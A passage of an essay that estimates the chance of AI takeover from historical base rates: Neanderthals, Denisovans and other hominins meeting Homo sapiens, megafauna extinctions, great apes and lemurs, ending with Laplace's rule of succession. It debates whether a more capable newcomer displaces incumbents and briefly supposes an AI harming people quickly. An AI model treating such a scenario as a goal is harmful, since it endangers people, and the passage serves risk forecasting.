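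Climate is the remaining possible cause of the Neanderthals' extinction. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia 145 ka to 30 ka* estimated how much land had a climate that suited Neanderthals, and found that this area had been shrinking since the last warm period before they died out. However, it had been about as small roughly 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and Neanderthals survived each time. An obvious difference the last time was the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

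None of these studies is conclusive, but together they make it more likely than not that Neanderthals would have lasted longer if *Homo sapiens* had stayed away, since they had survived small populations and bad climates before. This conclusion depends heavily on timing, and it leaves largely open how *Homo sapiens* would have hastened their extinction.

### Whether Neanderthals were less intelligent

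Neanderthals belong in the reference class for AI only if *Homo sapiens* was more intelligent than they were. *Living on the edge* reports that the most common hypothesis for Neanderthal extinction is competition with *Homo sapiens*, who had greater technical skill and cognitive ability, while Neanderthals had a narrower diet and smaller social networks. It also notes that some prehistorians dispute this superiority.

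The evidence that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* differed in intelligence has weakened as archaeologists have learned more about Neanderthals. The El Sidrón paper cites growing evidence that they behaved symbolically, made complex tools and ate a flexible diet, and it adds that their teeth and skeletons matured at about the same overall pace as ours. Brain size is a crude measure that separates *Homo naledi* from *Homo sapiens*, but Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours.

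The Châtelperronian industry, which includes blades, bone tools and personal ornaments, may also be evidence of Neanderthal intelligence. If Neanderthals made these things, as the only human remains in its layers suggest, they could do much of what archaeologists once thought distinctive of *Homo sapiens*. Critics reply that the remains may not belong with the tools, or that Neanderthals learned some of the techniques from *Homo sapiens*. But the industry began before similar *Homo sapiens* tools appeared in the region, so contact could explain only its later features, and learning a technique from others also takes intelligence.

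The reasoning is circular if researchers infer from the Neanderthals' disappearance that *Homo sapiens* was more intelligent, then use the same disappearance as evidence that more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones. Independent evidence that *Homo sapiens* was more intelligent is weak, so the encounter with Neanderthals, the best documented of the hominin encounters, is a doubtful test of the second species argument.

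### Encounters that Homo sapiens did not win at first

*Homo sapiens* also left Africa long before the expansion that ended with the disappearance of Neanderthals. Fossils from the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel place the species there roughly 120,000 to 90,000 years ago, but fossils from the same region that are about 60,000 years old are Neanderthal. Some researchers also attribute a partial skull from Apidima Cave in Greece, about 210,000 years old, to *Homo sapiens*. Others dispute this, partly because so little of the skull survives. A second skull from the cave, about 40,000 years younger, looks Neanderthal.

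Early arrivals in Europe did not last either. At Grotte Mandrin in south-eastern France, archaeologists found a child's tooth that they attribute to *Homo sapiens*, in a layer between 58,000 and 51,000 years old. Djakovic and colleagues point out that there is no further sign of *Homo sapiens* in France for some 12,000 to 14,000 years. Groups that reached Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria around 47,000 to 44,000 years ago seem to have left no visible genetic trace in present-day Europeans.

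Neanderthals also had ancestry from still earlier contact with the modern human lineage. *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* dates the split between the main ancestral populations of Neanderthals and modern humans to 825,000 to 694,000 years ago. But their mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, shares an ancestor only 495,000 to 387,000 years ago, and their Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, share an even more recent one. These dates are possible only if people from the modern human lineage later had children with the ancestors of Neanderthals. About 5 per cent of Neanderthal ancestry came from this mixing, a larger share than most people outside Africa now have from Neanderthals. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* also finds modern human ancestry in Neanderthals,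 from around 200,000 years ago.

The Neanderthals' ancestors may have absorbed a population close to early *Homo sapiens*, which would be a loss for that population if absorption counts as one. A count of meetings should include that case and the failed arrivals in the Levant and Europe as trials in which the incumbents survived. A count of species would miss all of them because Neanderthals later disappeared.

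These episodes also make it harder to attribute the later success of *Homo sapiens* to intelligence alone. If the species was already as intelligent when it first reached the Levant, something else must have changed before it succeeded, such as its technology or its numbers. But its brain may have changed in the meantime, or the early arrivals may have disappeared because the climate changed, not because Neanderthals defeated them. The fossils show where each group lived, but not why the earlier group left.

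### Denisovans

Geneticists first identified the Denisovans, close relatives of Neanderthals, from DNA in a finger bone from Denisova Cave in Siberia. For years, almost nothing was known about what Denisovans looked like. Then in 2025, researchers used ancient proteins and mitochondrial DNA to identify a nearly complete skull from Harbin in north-eastern China as Denisovan. The skull is at least 146,000 years old and held a brain as large as that of living people. Judging by brain size, the case for calling Denisovans less intelligent than Homo sapiens is no stronger than it is for Neanderthals.

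The Harbin skull shows what Denisovans looked like, but it is far too old to help date their extinction. A rib from Baishiya Karst Cave on the Tibetan Plateau could be anywhere from about 48,000 to 32,000 years old, so it is very uncertain when they died out. *The archaeology of climate change* places the extinction of both Denisovans and Neanderthals around 47,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* spread widely across Eurasia. This rough date comes from a list of events that coincide with changes in climate, and for Neanderthals it is several thousand years earlier than the fossil dates allow.

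People in New Guinea and Aboriginal Australians inherited a few per cent of their DNA from Denisovans, and many other people in Asia inherited smaller amounts. Homo sapiens and Denisovans therefore met and had children, probably in more than one place, but nobody knows how long they lived alongside each other.

Researchers know of too few Denisovan sites to compare explanations for the Denisovans' disappearance as they have for the Neanderthals'. Competition, small numbers, climate and absorption are all possible. Denisovans clearly count as a trial, and they count as a loss if absorption is treated as one. Attributing that loss to *Homo sapiens* relies on the rough coincidence in time and on the comparison with Neanderthals.

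### Island species and other candidates

The *Homo floresiensis* bones from Liang Bua, the cave where excavators found the species, are about 100,000 to 60,000 years old, and the most recent stone tools attributed to it are about 50,000 years old. Thomas Sutikna and colleagues reported these dates in 2016 after further excavation. Earlier dating had suggested that the species survived until 18,000 years ago or later, tens of thousands of years after *Homo sapiens* reached the region, which made it look like a clear case of long coexistence.

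*Homo sapiens* was in Southeast Asia and Oceania by about 47,000 years ago, according to the Max Planck Society, and may have arrived earlier. It could have overlapped briefly with *Homo floresiensis* on Flores or missed it entirely. There is no direct evidence that the two species met, and nobody can test for interbreeding because attempts to recover DNA from the Liang Bua bones have failed.

Work published in 2025 linked the decline of *Homo floresiensis* at Liang Bua to a long drying of the climate, a plausible cause that did not involve *Homo sapiens*. The drier climate could also have pushed survivors towards other parts of the island, where they may have met *Homo sapiens* later. Evidence from one cave can't rule this out, because the last bones there may not belong to the last members of the species.

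*Homo luzonensis* is an even less certain case. Researchers know it from a few teeth and bones, at least 50,000 years old, found in Callao Cave on Luzon in the Philippines. They have no evidence of contact with *Homo sapiens* and no reliable date for its disappearance, so including it as a trial would mean guessing both that the two species met and how the meeting ended.

On present dates, late *Homo erectus* appears to have died out before it could meet *Homo sapiens*. *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020) dates the last secure *Homo erectus* remains, which come from Java, to between 117,000 and 107,000 years ago. It places the arrival of *Homo sapiens* there at around 60,000 years ago, more than 45,000 years later. A younger *Homo erectus* fossil could close the gap.

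*Homo naledi* may have been alive at the same time as early *Homo sapiens*, but there is no evidence that the two met, and it is not known when *Homo naledi* died out.

*Homo sapiens* may also have met hominins that nobody has matched to a fossil. Raia and colleagues mention that two further species, or at least two distinct populations, from eastern Asia may have contributed to the DNA of living people. If so, the list of named hominins that *Homo sapiens* met is incomplete, and we know about the missing ones only because they left descendants.

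### How Freitas-Groff reached 1 in 18

Freitas-Groff found loose claims that *Homo sapiens* had driven many human species extinct, but once he left out interbreeding, only Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis* remained as possible cases. He thought the suggestions about *Homo floresiensis* were "pretty rough", so he settled on one species. The result looked similar to the range of about 0.5 to 6 per cent that he had taken from species extinctions in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, so he gave that reference class more weight.

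He based his view that climate drove most of the extinctions on the paper by Raia and colleagues, which he thought was the best on the subject. They collected 2,754 age estimates for fossils and tools and assigned them to six species of *Homo*, including our own. They then used a climate emulator, a fast statistical approximation of a full climate model, to reconstruct the temperature, rainfall and plant growth at each site in steps of 1,000 years.

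The study divided each species' record into periods and measured how much of its total climatic range the species occupied in each period, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* (a likely ancestor of Neanderthals) and the Neanderthals all showed a sharp drop in the last period before they disappeared. The other three species showed no such drop. Two of them, *Homo habilis* and *Homo ergaster*, probably evolved into later species rather than truly going extinct, and the third was *Homo sapiens*.

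In a second analysis, Raia and colleagues used the climates a species had lived in earlier to predict how badly the climate of its last period would affect it. They found that the three extinct species were more vulnerable than *Homo sapiens*. For Neanderthals, this was true even when the prediction used only periods before *Homo sapiens* reached Europe, so competition can't explain all of their vulnerability. Raia and colleagues conclude that climate was the primary factor in the extinction of *Homo* species.

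The study tested three extinctions, and only the Neanderthals' clearly involved *Homo sapiens*. *Homo erectus* disappeared from Java long before our species arrived. The last known sites of *Homo heidelbergensis* are at least 50,000 years older than the first *Homo sapiens* site outside Africa. Raia and colleagues conclude that competition with *Homo sapiens* probably increased the Neanderthals' risk of extinction. They left out Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis*, *Homo luzonensis* and *Homo naledi* because their fossils come from too few places and periods.

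Their list of species may also need revision. They assign skulls from Dali and Jinniushan in China to *Homo heidelbergensis*, but some researchers group both with the Harbin skull. If the two skulls are also Denisovan, part of the *Homo heidelbergensis* record belongs to a population that survived long enough to meet *Homo sapiens*, and the extinction date for *Homo heidelbergensis* would change.

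Competition could also explain the climate result for Neanderthals, because a competitor can drive a species out of some habitats and so narrow the range of climates it occupies. Raia and colleagues checked for this by testing whether the Neanderthals' geographical range was unusually small at the end, and it was not. But they measured range by drawing a boundary around the outermost sites, so a population broken into scattered pockets could still appear to have a large range.

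Linch, whose question had prompted the count, was skeptical of relying on climate as the explanation. He recalled that some scholars had also blamed climate for the megafauna extinctions, an explanation now generally considered much less credible than human activity. Freitas-Groff agreed that humans caused the megafauna extinctions but was unsure whether they also caused the extinctions within *Homo*, because most of those happened much earlier. He still thought climate had the most support in the literature, but said he had not given the comparison much thought.

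Freitas-Groff's answer works well for *Homo erectus* in Java, which *Homo sapiens* can't have displaced if *erectus* died out before *sapiens* arrived. It works less well for Neanderthals, Denisovans and perhaps *Homo floresiensis*, which all disappeared while *Homo sapiens* was spreading across Eurasia. The role of competition among earlier members of the genus is also less settled than he assumed. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* found that extinction rates in *Homo* were lower when more *Homo* species were alive. This could mean that newer species repeatedly replaced older ones, or that pulses of climate change affected several species together.

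The main problem with the 1 in 18 rate is that it counts species that never met *Homo sapiens*. Many of the 18 either died out before *Homo sapiens* existed or lived where it had not yet gone, and including them makes the rate too low.

If the count requires firm evidence of contact, only Neanderthals and Denisovans qualify. Both disappeared as separate groups but left descendants. The count is therefore 0 in 2 if only extinction without descendants counts as a loss, and 2 in 2 if absorption also counts, before any adjustment for how much of the loss to attribute to Homo sapiens. Freitas-Groff's only possible loss was the Neanderthals, but he also excluded species that disappeared by interbreeding. The Neanderthals mostly died off, but some had children with Homo sapiens, and his rule doesn't cover that case.

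| Case | Contact with *Homo sapiens* | Outcome for the incumbent | Likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Certain from DNA; about 1,400 to 5,400 years of overlap, depending on region and method | Gone by about 40,000 years ago; 1 to 2 per cent of the DNA of most non-Africans | *Homo sapiens* acting on a small population, with climate contributing in some regions | High on contact and outcome, moderate on cause |
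| Denisovans | Certain from DNA; length of overlap unknown | Gone at an uncertain date, perhaps after 48,000 years ago; up to a few per cent of the DNA of some living people | Unknown | High on contact, low on date and cause |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Possible but unproven | Last bones about 60,000 years old and last tools about 50,000; no known descendants | Drying climate, perhaps with *Homo sapiens* later | Low |
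| *Homo luzonensis* | No evidence | Extinct at an unknown date after at least 50,000 years ago | Unknown | Very low |
| Late *Homo erectus* | None on present dates | Last secure remains 117,000 to 107,000 years old | Climate | Moderate that it was not a trial |
| *Homo naledi* | Lived at the same time, but no evidence of a meeting | Extinct at an unknown date | Unknown | Very low |
| Neanderthals facing earlier arrivals | Likely in the Levant; uncertain in Greece and France | Survived, and held the region afterwards | Unknown; perhaps small numbers of newcomers or a change of climate | Moderate on outcome, low on cause |

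## Large animals and great apes

The hominin record includes only two cases with firm evidence of contact with *Homo sapiens*. There are hundreds among large animals, because *Homo sapiens* met mammoths, ground sloths, giant kangaroos and many others as it spread around the world. With so many cases, we can compare one region with another and large species with small ones.

### How many species disappeared

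The estimate in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that half of all megafauna species died out comes from a 2008 paper by the palaeoecologist Anthony Barnosky. Freitas-Groff also used the paper's figure of 67 per cent for the loss of genera (groups of closely related species), which is the highest extinction rate in his species reference class.

Newer compilations support the figure for species. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count the living and extinct mammal species of the last 129,000 years, excluding humans, sea mammals and species that lived only on islands. Of the 292 species that weighed 45 kg or more, 151 (52 per cent) have died out. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) likewise reports that about half of all mammal species weighing at least 45 kg died out, as did a third of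 those weighing at least 9 kg.

The figure for genera is harder to use. A genus dies out only when its last species does, so genera can have a higher extinction rate than species only if the lost genera had fewer species, on average, than the surviving ones. If Barnosky's two figures describe the same animals, the surviving genera must have had at least twice as many species, on average, as the lost ones. A count of genera would also class *Homo* as a survivor, although only one of its species is still alive. The 50 per cent figure is therefore the better one for estimating the chance that a single species dies out.

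Even that figure depends on how palaeontologists classify fossils. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) lists 177 species of at least 10 kg as lost worldwide or from a whole continent, and excludes another 27 because their dates or classification were uncertain. It includes only two species of North American horse, for example. New fossil finds have mostly added to the known losses, according to Svenning and colleagues, so the true share is probably somewhat higher than the published figures.

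A few species are difficult to score. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, but it has more than a billion domesticated descendants, which makes its lineage one of the most numerous among large mammals. It would therefore be a loss in a count of wild species but not in a count of lineages.

### What the order of arrival shows

People reached different parts of the world at very different times, so it is possible to check whether the extinctions followed their arrival. Most of the extinction dates in the table below come from Svenning and colleagues, and the African figure comes from Sandom and colleagues. *Influence of continental history on the ecological specialization and macroevolutionary processes* cites the South American estimate from earlier work. The North American figure comes from *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna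 declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021), which favours climate as the cause.

| Region | Arrival of *Homo sapiens* | When large animals disappeared | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Evolved in Africa | Scattered over a long period | At most 13 per cent of mammal species of 10 kg or more in any one country |
| Australia and New Guinea | Between about 72,000 and 44,000 years ago | Mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | In Australia, every land species of 50 kg or more |
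| The Americas | About 15,000 years ago, perhaps earlier | From about 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 years ago | About 80 per cent of large genera in North America and 80 per cent of large species in South America |
| Madagascar | Disputed, but probably at least 1,500 years ago | About 1,000 years ago | All the giant lemurs and elephant birds |
| New Zealand | About 750 years ago | About 600 years ago | All the moa, a group of flightless birds |

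Europe and Asia fall between Africa and the Americas, with losses that vary a great deal from country to country.

People spread through the Americas as the last ice age was ending, so the extinctions there can't by themselves show whether people or the changing climate caused them. New Zealand and Madagascar are more informative, since their large animals disappeared thousands of years later, during a period of fairly stable climate. Ground sloths also survived on the islands of the Antilles until about 4,000 years ago, long after most of their relatives on the American mainland had gone. A worldwide change of climate should not have spared the islands for so long, whereas the late arrival of people there explains the delay.

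Earlier ice ages provide a second test of whether climate caused the extinctions. Elephants and their relatives lived in North America for 16 million years and in Europe for 18 million, surviving many severe climate swings, but vanished from both within roughly the last 10,000 years. Svenning and colleagues found no sign that the last ice age was harsher than the ones before it. They also argue that the recent extinctions disproportionately affected large animals, unlike earlier climate changes, which killed off trees and molluscs.

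Fungal spores date some declines more precisely. Certain fungi grow on the droppings of large herbivores, and their spores collect in lake mud, so fewer spores indicate fewer animals. In north-eastern Australia the spores declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. In eastern North America they declined before the Younger Dryas, a sudden cold spell that began about 12,900 years ago and is often cited as a climatic cause of the declines. At some sites in Brazil and Peru, however, the decline coincided with a change in climate.

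The Australian evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Archaeologists have found no sites there where people killed the extinct animals, and some researchers argue that several species disappeared well before people came. Any species that did so doesn't count as a trial, because it never met *Homo sapiens*. The same is true of late *Homo erectus*. But two teams rejected climate as the main cause of the Australian extinctions: Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, and van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction*.

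### Why Africa lost fewer

Africa has had hominin hunters longer than anywhere else and lost the smallest share of its large mammals. The usual explanation is that African animals evolved alongside hominins and had time to adapt as hunting slowly became more effective, whereas the first hunters that animals in Australia and the Americas met were already skilled. Nobody has shown what the adaptation was, though wariness and faster breeding are plausible.

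Africa's low extinction rate has two other possible explanations. Diseases and parasites that had evolved with hominins may have kept human numbers down there. Or hominins may have killed off the most vulnerable African species long before the period these counts cover, so that the rate describes only the hardier animals that were left. Svenning and colleagues cite butchered remains of some African animals that died out early, but other researchers attribute those extinctions to climate.

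The explanations affect the base rate differently. If gradual exposure protected African animals, a forecaster who expects AI to improve slowly might prefer the African rate to the American one. But the animals had hundreds of thousands of years and many generations to adapt, while even slow progress in AI would happen within a few human generations. If the vulnerable species had already died out, the African rate is too low and gives no reason for reassurance.

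### Global tests of people against climate

Sandom and colleagues tried to separate the effects of climate and hominins statistically. For each of 229 countries, they calculated the share of large mammal species lost between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They then checked how well climate and hominin history predicted those shares. The climate measures included the change in temperature between the height of the last ice age and today, and how fast an animal would have had to move to keep up with shifting rainfall. For hominin history, they sorted countries into those where hominins evolved, those where earlier hominins such as Neanderthals lived before *Homo sapiens* arrived, and those where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin.

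Hominin history accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in large-mammal losses between countries, and climate for 20 per cent. Adding climate to a model that already included hominin history improved it only slightly. In the final model, larger temperature changes were associated with larger losses only where earlier hominins had lived, which is mostly Europe and Asia. California had a fairly stable climate but lost 21 species, or 53 per cent of its large mammals. South America and sub-Saharan Africa had similar changes in climate but very different losses.

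The 64 per cent measures how well a three-way division of the map predicts where losses were heavy, not the share of extinctions that people caused. Since the division largely follows the continents, any other difference between Africa, Eurasia and the rest of the world would also have raised its score. The division even predicted losses better than people's arrival date did, which fits a little poorly with a theory that ties the losses to arrival. The climate measures were also crude, because they compared two points in time and could miss short, violent swings in between.

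*Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* used similar models to predict how severe the extinctions were and how strongly they favoured large species. Models that included the presence and migration of hominins performed better than every model that used climate alone. Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, used extinction dates and found that climate played a negligible role. These results are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because the research groups overlap. Faurby worked on two of the papers, and Jens-Christian Svenning's group at Aarhus University has produced much of the global work, including the 2024 review.

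### The case for climate in North America

Stewart and colleagues make the strongest case for climate as the cause of the extinctions in North America, the continent that inspired the "overkill" theory that hunters wiped out the large animals. If hunting was responsible, they reasoned, animals should have become scarcer as people became more numerous. To estimate both populations, they counted radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, such as hearths and skeletons for people and bones for animals, and treated more remains as a sign of a larger population.

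A radiocarbon date is a range of possible years. Earlier studies had added these ranges together, which mixes up uncertainty about dates with real changes in numbers. Stewart and colleagues instead generated many possible sequences of events that fitted the dates, ran a regression on each one and combined the results. They found no relationship between the numbers of people and of large animals from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, but large animals became scarcer when temperatures fell, as measured in Greenland ice. They got the same result when they analysed kinds of animal and regions separately, and when they extended the climate analysis to cover 20,000 to 10,000 years ago.

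The data came from *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018), which used the older method and linked extinctions to hunting in three cases and to climate in five. The same dates therefore support either a mixed explanation or a purely climatic one, depending on the statistical method.

Other evidence from North America favours climate as the cause of the extinctions. Sites where people clearly killed large animals are scarce, bison had lost genetic diversity before people arrived, and a species of spruce also died out. Sandom and colleagues reply that kill sites are no rarer than one would expect after so long.

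The dated remains may not track population size well enough to support either view. Pelton and colleagues objected in 2022 that no accurate proxy for population exists in North America for this period, and Stewart and colleagues published a reply. Even if the remains do track population size, the test looks for animals declining as people multiplied, and a small, steady population of hunters could have gradually depleted a slow-breeding species without leaving that pattern. It is also unclear why the cold at the end of this ice age should have been fatal when the same kinds of animal had survived earlier cold periods. The correlation with temperature may be real but reflect an ordinary decline from which the animals would have recovered without hunting.

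Researchers disagree about what caused the extinctions of large animals. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers published since 1959. People were the main cause in 23 per cent of them, climate in another 23 per cent and a mixture in 20 per cent, while most of the rest gave no main cause. People are the main cause in nearly all studies of islands and most global studies, but climate is the more common explanation in work on Eurasia and the Arctic. In ecology journals, 36 per cent of papers give people as the main cause and 17 per cent give climate, while in journals on the ice ages 31 per cent give climate and 15 per cent give people. More than half of archaeology papers give no main cause.

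These percentages can't be used as the probability that people caused a given extinction, since many of the papers cover different animals in different places. On balance, the global pattern makes it likely that most of the lost species would have lasted longer without people, though there is more doubt about northern Eurasia and North America. Attributing 80 per cent of the losses to people reduces Svenning and colleagues' 52 per cent to about 41 per cent. Attributing half to people, as someone might if they accepted Stewart and colleagues' result and extended it to other continents, reduces it to 26 per cent.

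### Why large animals were vulnerable

Body size predicted extinction better than almost any other trait. On the continents, the spread of *Homo sapiens* coincided with the loss of 40 of the 48 mammal species that weighed a tonne or more (83 per cent). The share lost was 55 per cent among species of 100 to 500 kg, 32 per cent among those of 45 to 100 kg, 3 per cent among those of 1 to 22 kg, and less than 1 per cent among those under 1 kg.

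Large animals are more rewarding to hunt, but the main reason is that they breed slowly. They take years to mature, have long pregnancies and usually bear one young at a time. Adults of the largest species had few natural predators, so they did not need to replace themselves quickly before people came. A simple model shows how little hunting it takes to exterminate such a species. If a population would grow by a fraction b each year without hunters, and hunters kill a fraction h, then after t years its size is

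N(t) = N(0) × (1 + b − h)^t

Suppose a population of elephant-like animals can grow by 5 per cent a year and hunters kill 7 per cent of it each year (the figures are invented). It shrinks by 2 per cent a year, so 10,000 animals become fewer than 100 in about 230 years. A population of rabbit-like animals that can grow by 50 per cent a year keeps growing at the same rate of hunting until food runs short. Hunters can cause the slower-breeding animal's decline without being numerous, intending it or even noticing it.

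Growth rings in the tusks of mastodons, extinct relatives of elephants, show that the animals were maturing at younger ages during their last thousand years. Hungry animals usually mature later, so this is some evidence that mastodons had plenty to eat but were losing adults to hunters.

The megafauna rate is harder to apply to AI because breeding speed mattered. Humans weigh between 45 and 100 kg, so one could argue for that size class's rate of 32 per cent. Humans also breed slowly for their size. But breeding slowly was dangerous because Homo sapiens killed animals a few at a time over centuries, and an AI that harmed people might do it quickly or without killing anyone. If so, size and breeding speed would be poor guides to which class humans belong in.

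### What happened to the survivors

Most of the large species that survived became much rarer. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) estimated the past population sizes of 139 living species from their genomes. This is possible because a species that was once numerous carries more genetic variety from that time. They found declines in 91 per cent of the species, and the largest animals declined most. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, a timing that fits the spread of *Homo sapiens* better than changes in climate. They estimate that the total number of large mammals has fallen by 92 to 95 per cent over the past 50,000 years.

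If population collapse counts as a loss, the loss rate would be close to 100 per cent. If 52 per cent of large species died out and 91 per cent of the others declined, only about 4 per cent avoided a serious fall in numbers. This figure is rough because the two studies used different minimum sizes and some of the declines may have been mild.

According to Svenning and colleagues, 47 per cent of living mammal species weighing 10 kg or more are threatened with extinction. But populations can recover where people choose to let them. Since the 1960s, Europe's grey wolves have increased about nineteenfold, and its bison by far more.

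### Great apes

The other great apes are the closest living relatives of humans and the animals that Bostrom and Russell had in mind. There are seven species: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the western and eastern gorillas, and the Bornean, Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans. All seven still exist, so the extinction rate among them is 0 in 7.

All seven species of non-human great ape are threatened and declining, according to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species. It classes both gorilla species and all three orangutan species as critically endangered, the last category before extinction in the wild, and the chimpanzee and bonobo as endangered, one step lower. For a critically endangered ape, the decline is typically at least 80 per cent over three generations, or roughly 60 to 75 years. The rarest species, the Tapanuli orangutan,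 has fewer than 800 members, all in one area of forest in Sumatra.

Hunting, the clearing of forest for farms, mines and roads, and diseases such as Ebola cause most of the decline. Few of the people responsible want the apes to die out. The mountain gorilla, a subspecies of the eastern gorilla, is the exception to the decline. Its population has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because rangers guard it and vets treat it. Its recovery depends on people as much as the other apes' declines do, so anyone who counts survival that depends on the newcomer's choices as a loss would count all seven great ape species as losses.

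The 0 in 7 is also less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from a list of living species, which leaves out any that went extinct. Svenning and colleagues include several orangutans among the species that mainland southern Asia lost. If one of them was a separate species that met *Homo sapiens*, the count becomes 1 in 8, or 12.5 per cent. If two were, it becomes 2 in 9, or 22 per cent. They might instead have been local populations of the living species, in which case their disappearance was a loss of range and the count stays at zero.

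The great apes may have survived more because of where they live than because of their intelligence. All of them live in Africa or tropical Asia, where hominins had lived longest and where large animals of every kind were most likely to survive.

### Extinct apes and lemurs

A wider count should include other extinct primates, such as *Junzi imperialis*, a gibbon (one of the smaller apes). Researchers described it in 2018 from a partial skull and jaw that match no living species. The bones came from a Chinese tomb some 2,200 to 2,300 years old, probably that of the first emperor's grandmother, so the species had clearly met people. Human activity is the most likely cause of its extinction, since China has also lost most of its other gibbons in recent centuries. There are about 20 living species of gibbon, so adding them and *Junzi* to the seven great apes gives 1 loss in 28, or 3.6 per cent.

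Madagascar had at least 17 species of giant lemur, the largest about the size of a gorilla, and all of them died out after people reached the island. The more than 100 surviving lemur species all weigh less than 10 kg, while the extinct ones weighed about 10 kg or more. The loss rate is around 14 per cent for all lemurs and 100 per cent for the large ones. Hunting, the burning of forest and a drier climate may all have contributed, and nobody is sure how long people and giant lemurs coexisted.

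Giant lemurs, like great apes, were large, slow-breeding primates. The lemurs died out after people arrived suddenly on their island, while the great apes, which had lived alongside hominins for far longer, survived. One would expect this from the pattern among other large animals, which fared worse in the Americas, where people also arrived suddenly, than in Africa, where hominins had long been present.

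*Gigantopithecus blacki*, a relative of the orangutan and the largest ape known, does not belong in the count. It lived in southern China and died out between about 295,000 and 215,000 years ago, probably before *Homo sapiens* reached the region. Earlier hominins lived in China at the time, so a count that treats all hominins as the newcomer could include it. Researchers who dated its extinction attribute it to changes in the forest.

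### Admitting smaller animals

Most animal species that met humans still exist. The extinction rate for megafauna is high because the category includes only large animals, which fared worst. The table uses Svenning and colleagues' figures for continental mammals to show how the rate changes as the minimum weight falls.

| Minimum weight | Species | Extinct | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 48 | 40 | 83% |
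| 500 kg | 75 | 55 | 73% |
| 100 kg | 194 | 120 | 62% |
| 45 kg | 292 | 151 | 52% |
| 22 kg | 378 | 169 | 45% |
| 1 kg | 1,162 | 194 | 17% |
| None | 4,867 | 221 | 4.5% |

The usual cutoff for large animals, about 44 or 45 kg, is a convention among palaeontologists and has nothing to do with AI. Raising it to a tonne increases the loss rate to 83 per cent, and removing it lowers the rate to 4.5 per cent. The lower figures may be slightly too low, because the bones of small animals are easier to miss. They also leave out islands, where much smaller animals also went extinct.

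One argument for including small animals is that they also met Homo sapiens and faced the same gap in intelligence. Mice understand people no better than mammoths did, yet they have done well, which suggests that the gap alone does not doom a species. Small animals survived partly because they breed quickly and partly because people gained little by killing them. They therefore belong in the reference class only if a powerful AI could easily ignore humans, which seems doubtful while people control land, energy and the machines the AI runs on.

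Counting every animal species gives an extinction rate near zero. Biologists have named about a million species of insect, and adding them to the mammals would bring the rate below 1 per cent even if several thousand insect species had died out unnoticed.

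## Turning a small count into a probability

The count of large continental mammals covers 292 species, so adding or removing one hardly changes the share lost. The counts for the incumbents most like humans are much smaller. Among other hominins, only Neanderthals and Denisovans certainly met *Homo sapiens*, and including *Homo floresiensis* makes three trials. All three have disappeared, which is 3 losses in 3 if absorption counts as a loss. If only extinction without descendants counts, *Homo floresiensis* is the sole loss, which is 1 in 3. Both figures assume that *Homo sapiens* was fully responsible for every loss, which favors the second species argument. For the great apes, the count is 0 losses in 7.

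### Why the raw share is unsafe

The raw share is the number of losses divided by the number of trials, s/n. With 3 losses in 3 trials it is 100 per cent, so a forecaster who used it would be certain that humanity will lose to AI. With 0 losses in 7 trials it is 0 per cent, and she would be certain that humanity will survive.

Counts this small can't justify certainty, because they could easily arise by chance. If the true loss rate were 50 per cent, three incumbents in a row would be lost one time in eight. If it were 10 per cent, all seven great apes would survive 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). Tom Davidson's 2021 report on when AGI might arrive, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, similarly argues that someone who has seen the sun rise only three times shouldn't be certain that it will rise the next day.

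Shares of 0 and 100 per cent also cause trouble in later calculations. A geometric mean, which multiplies several rates together and takes a root, is zero if any one of them is zero. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses a geometric mean to combine its reference classes, and replaces any 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value. The calculation then works, but the replacement doesn't depend on how many cases produced the zero. It should, because no losses in 700 trials is much better evidence of safety than no losses in 7.

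### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula in the eighteenth century that does reflect it. After s losses in n trials, the probability that the next trial is a loss is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of loss, p. It also needs a prior, a probability distribution for p before anyone has counted a case. Laplace chose the uniform prior, in which p is as likely to lie between 0 and 1 per cent as in any other range of the same width, such as 50 to 51 per cent.

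The formula follows from these assumptions in a few steps, which are easiest to see on a line running from 0 to 1.

1. Drop a marker on the line at random. Its position is the loss rate p. It is equally likely to land anywhere, so the prior is uniform.
2. For each trial, drop a dot on the line at random, and call the trial a loss if the dot lands to the left of the marker. If the marker is at 0.7, each dot has a 70 per cent chance of landing to its left, so each trial has a 70 per cent chance of being a loss.
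3. After n trials the line holds n dots and one marker. These n + 1 objects divide it into n + 2 gaps.
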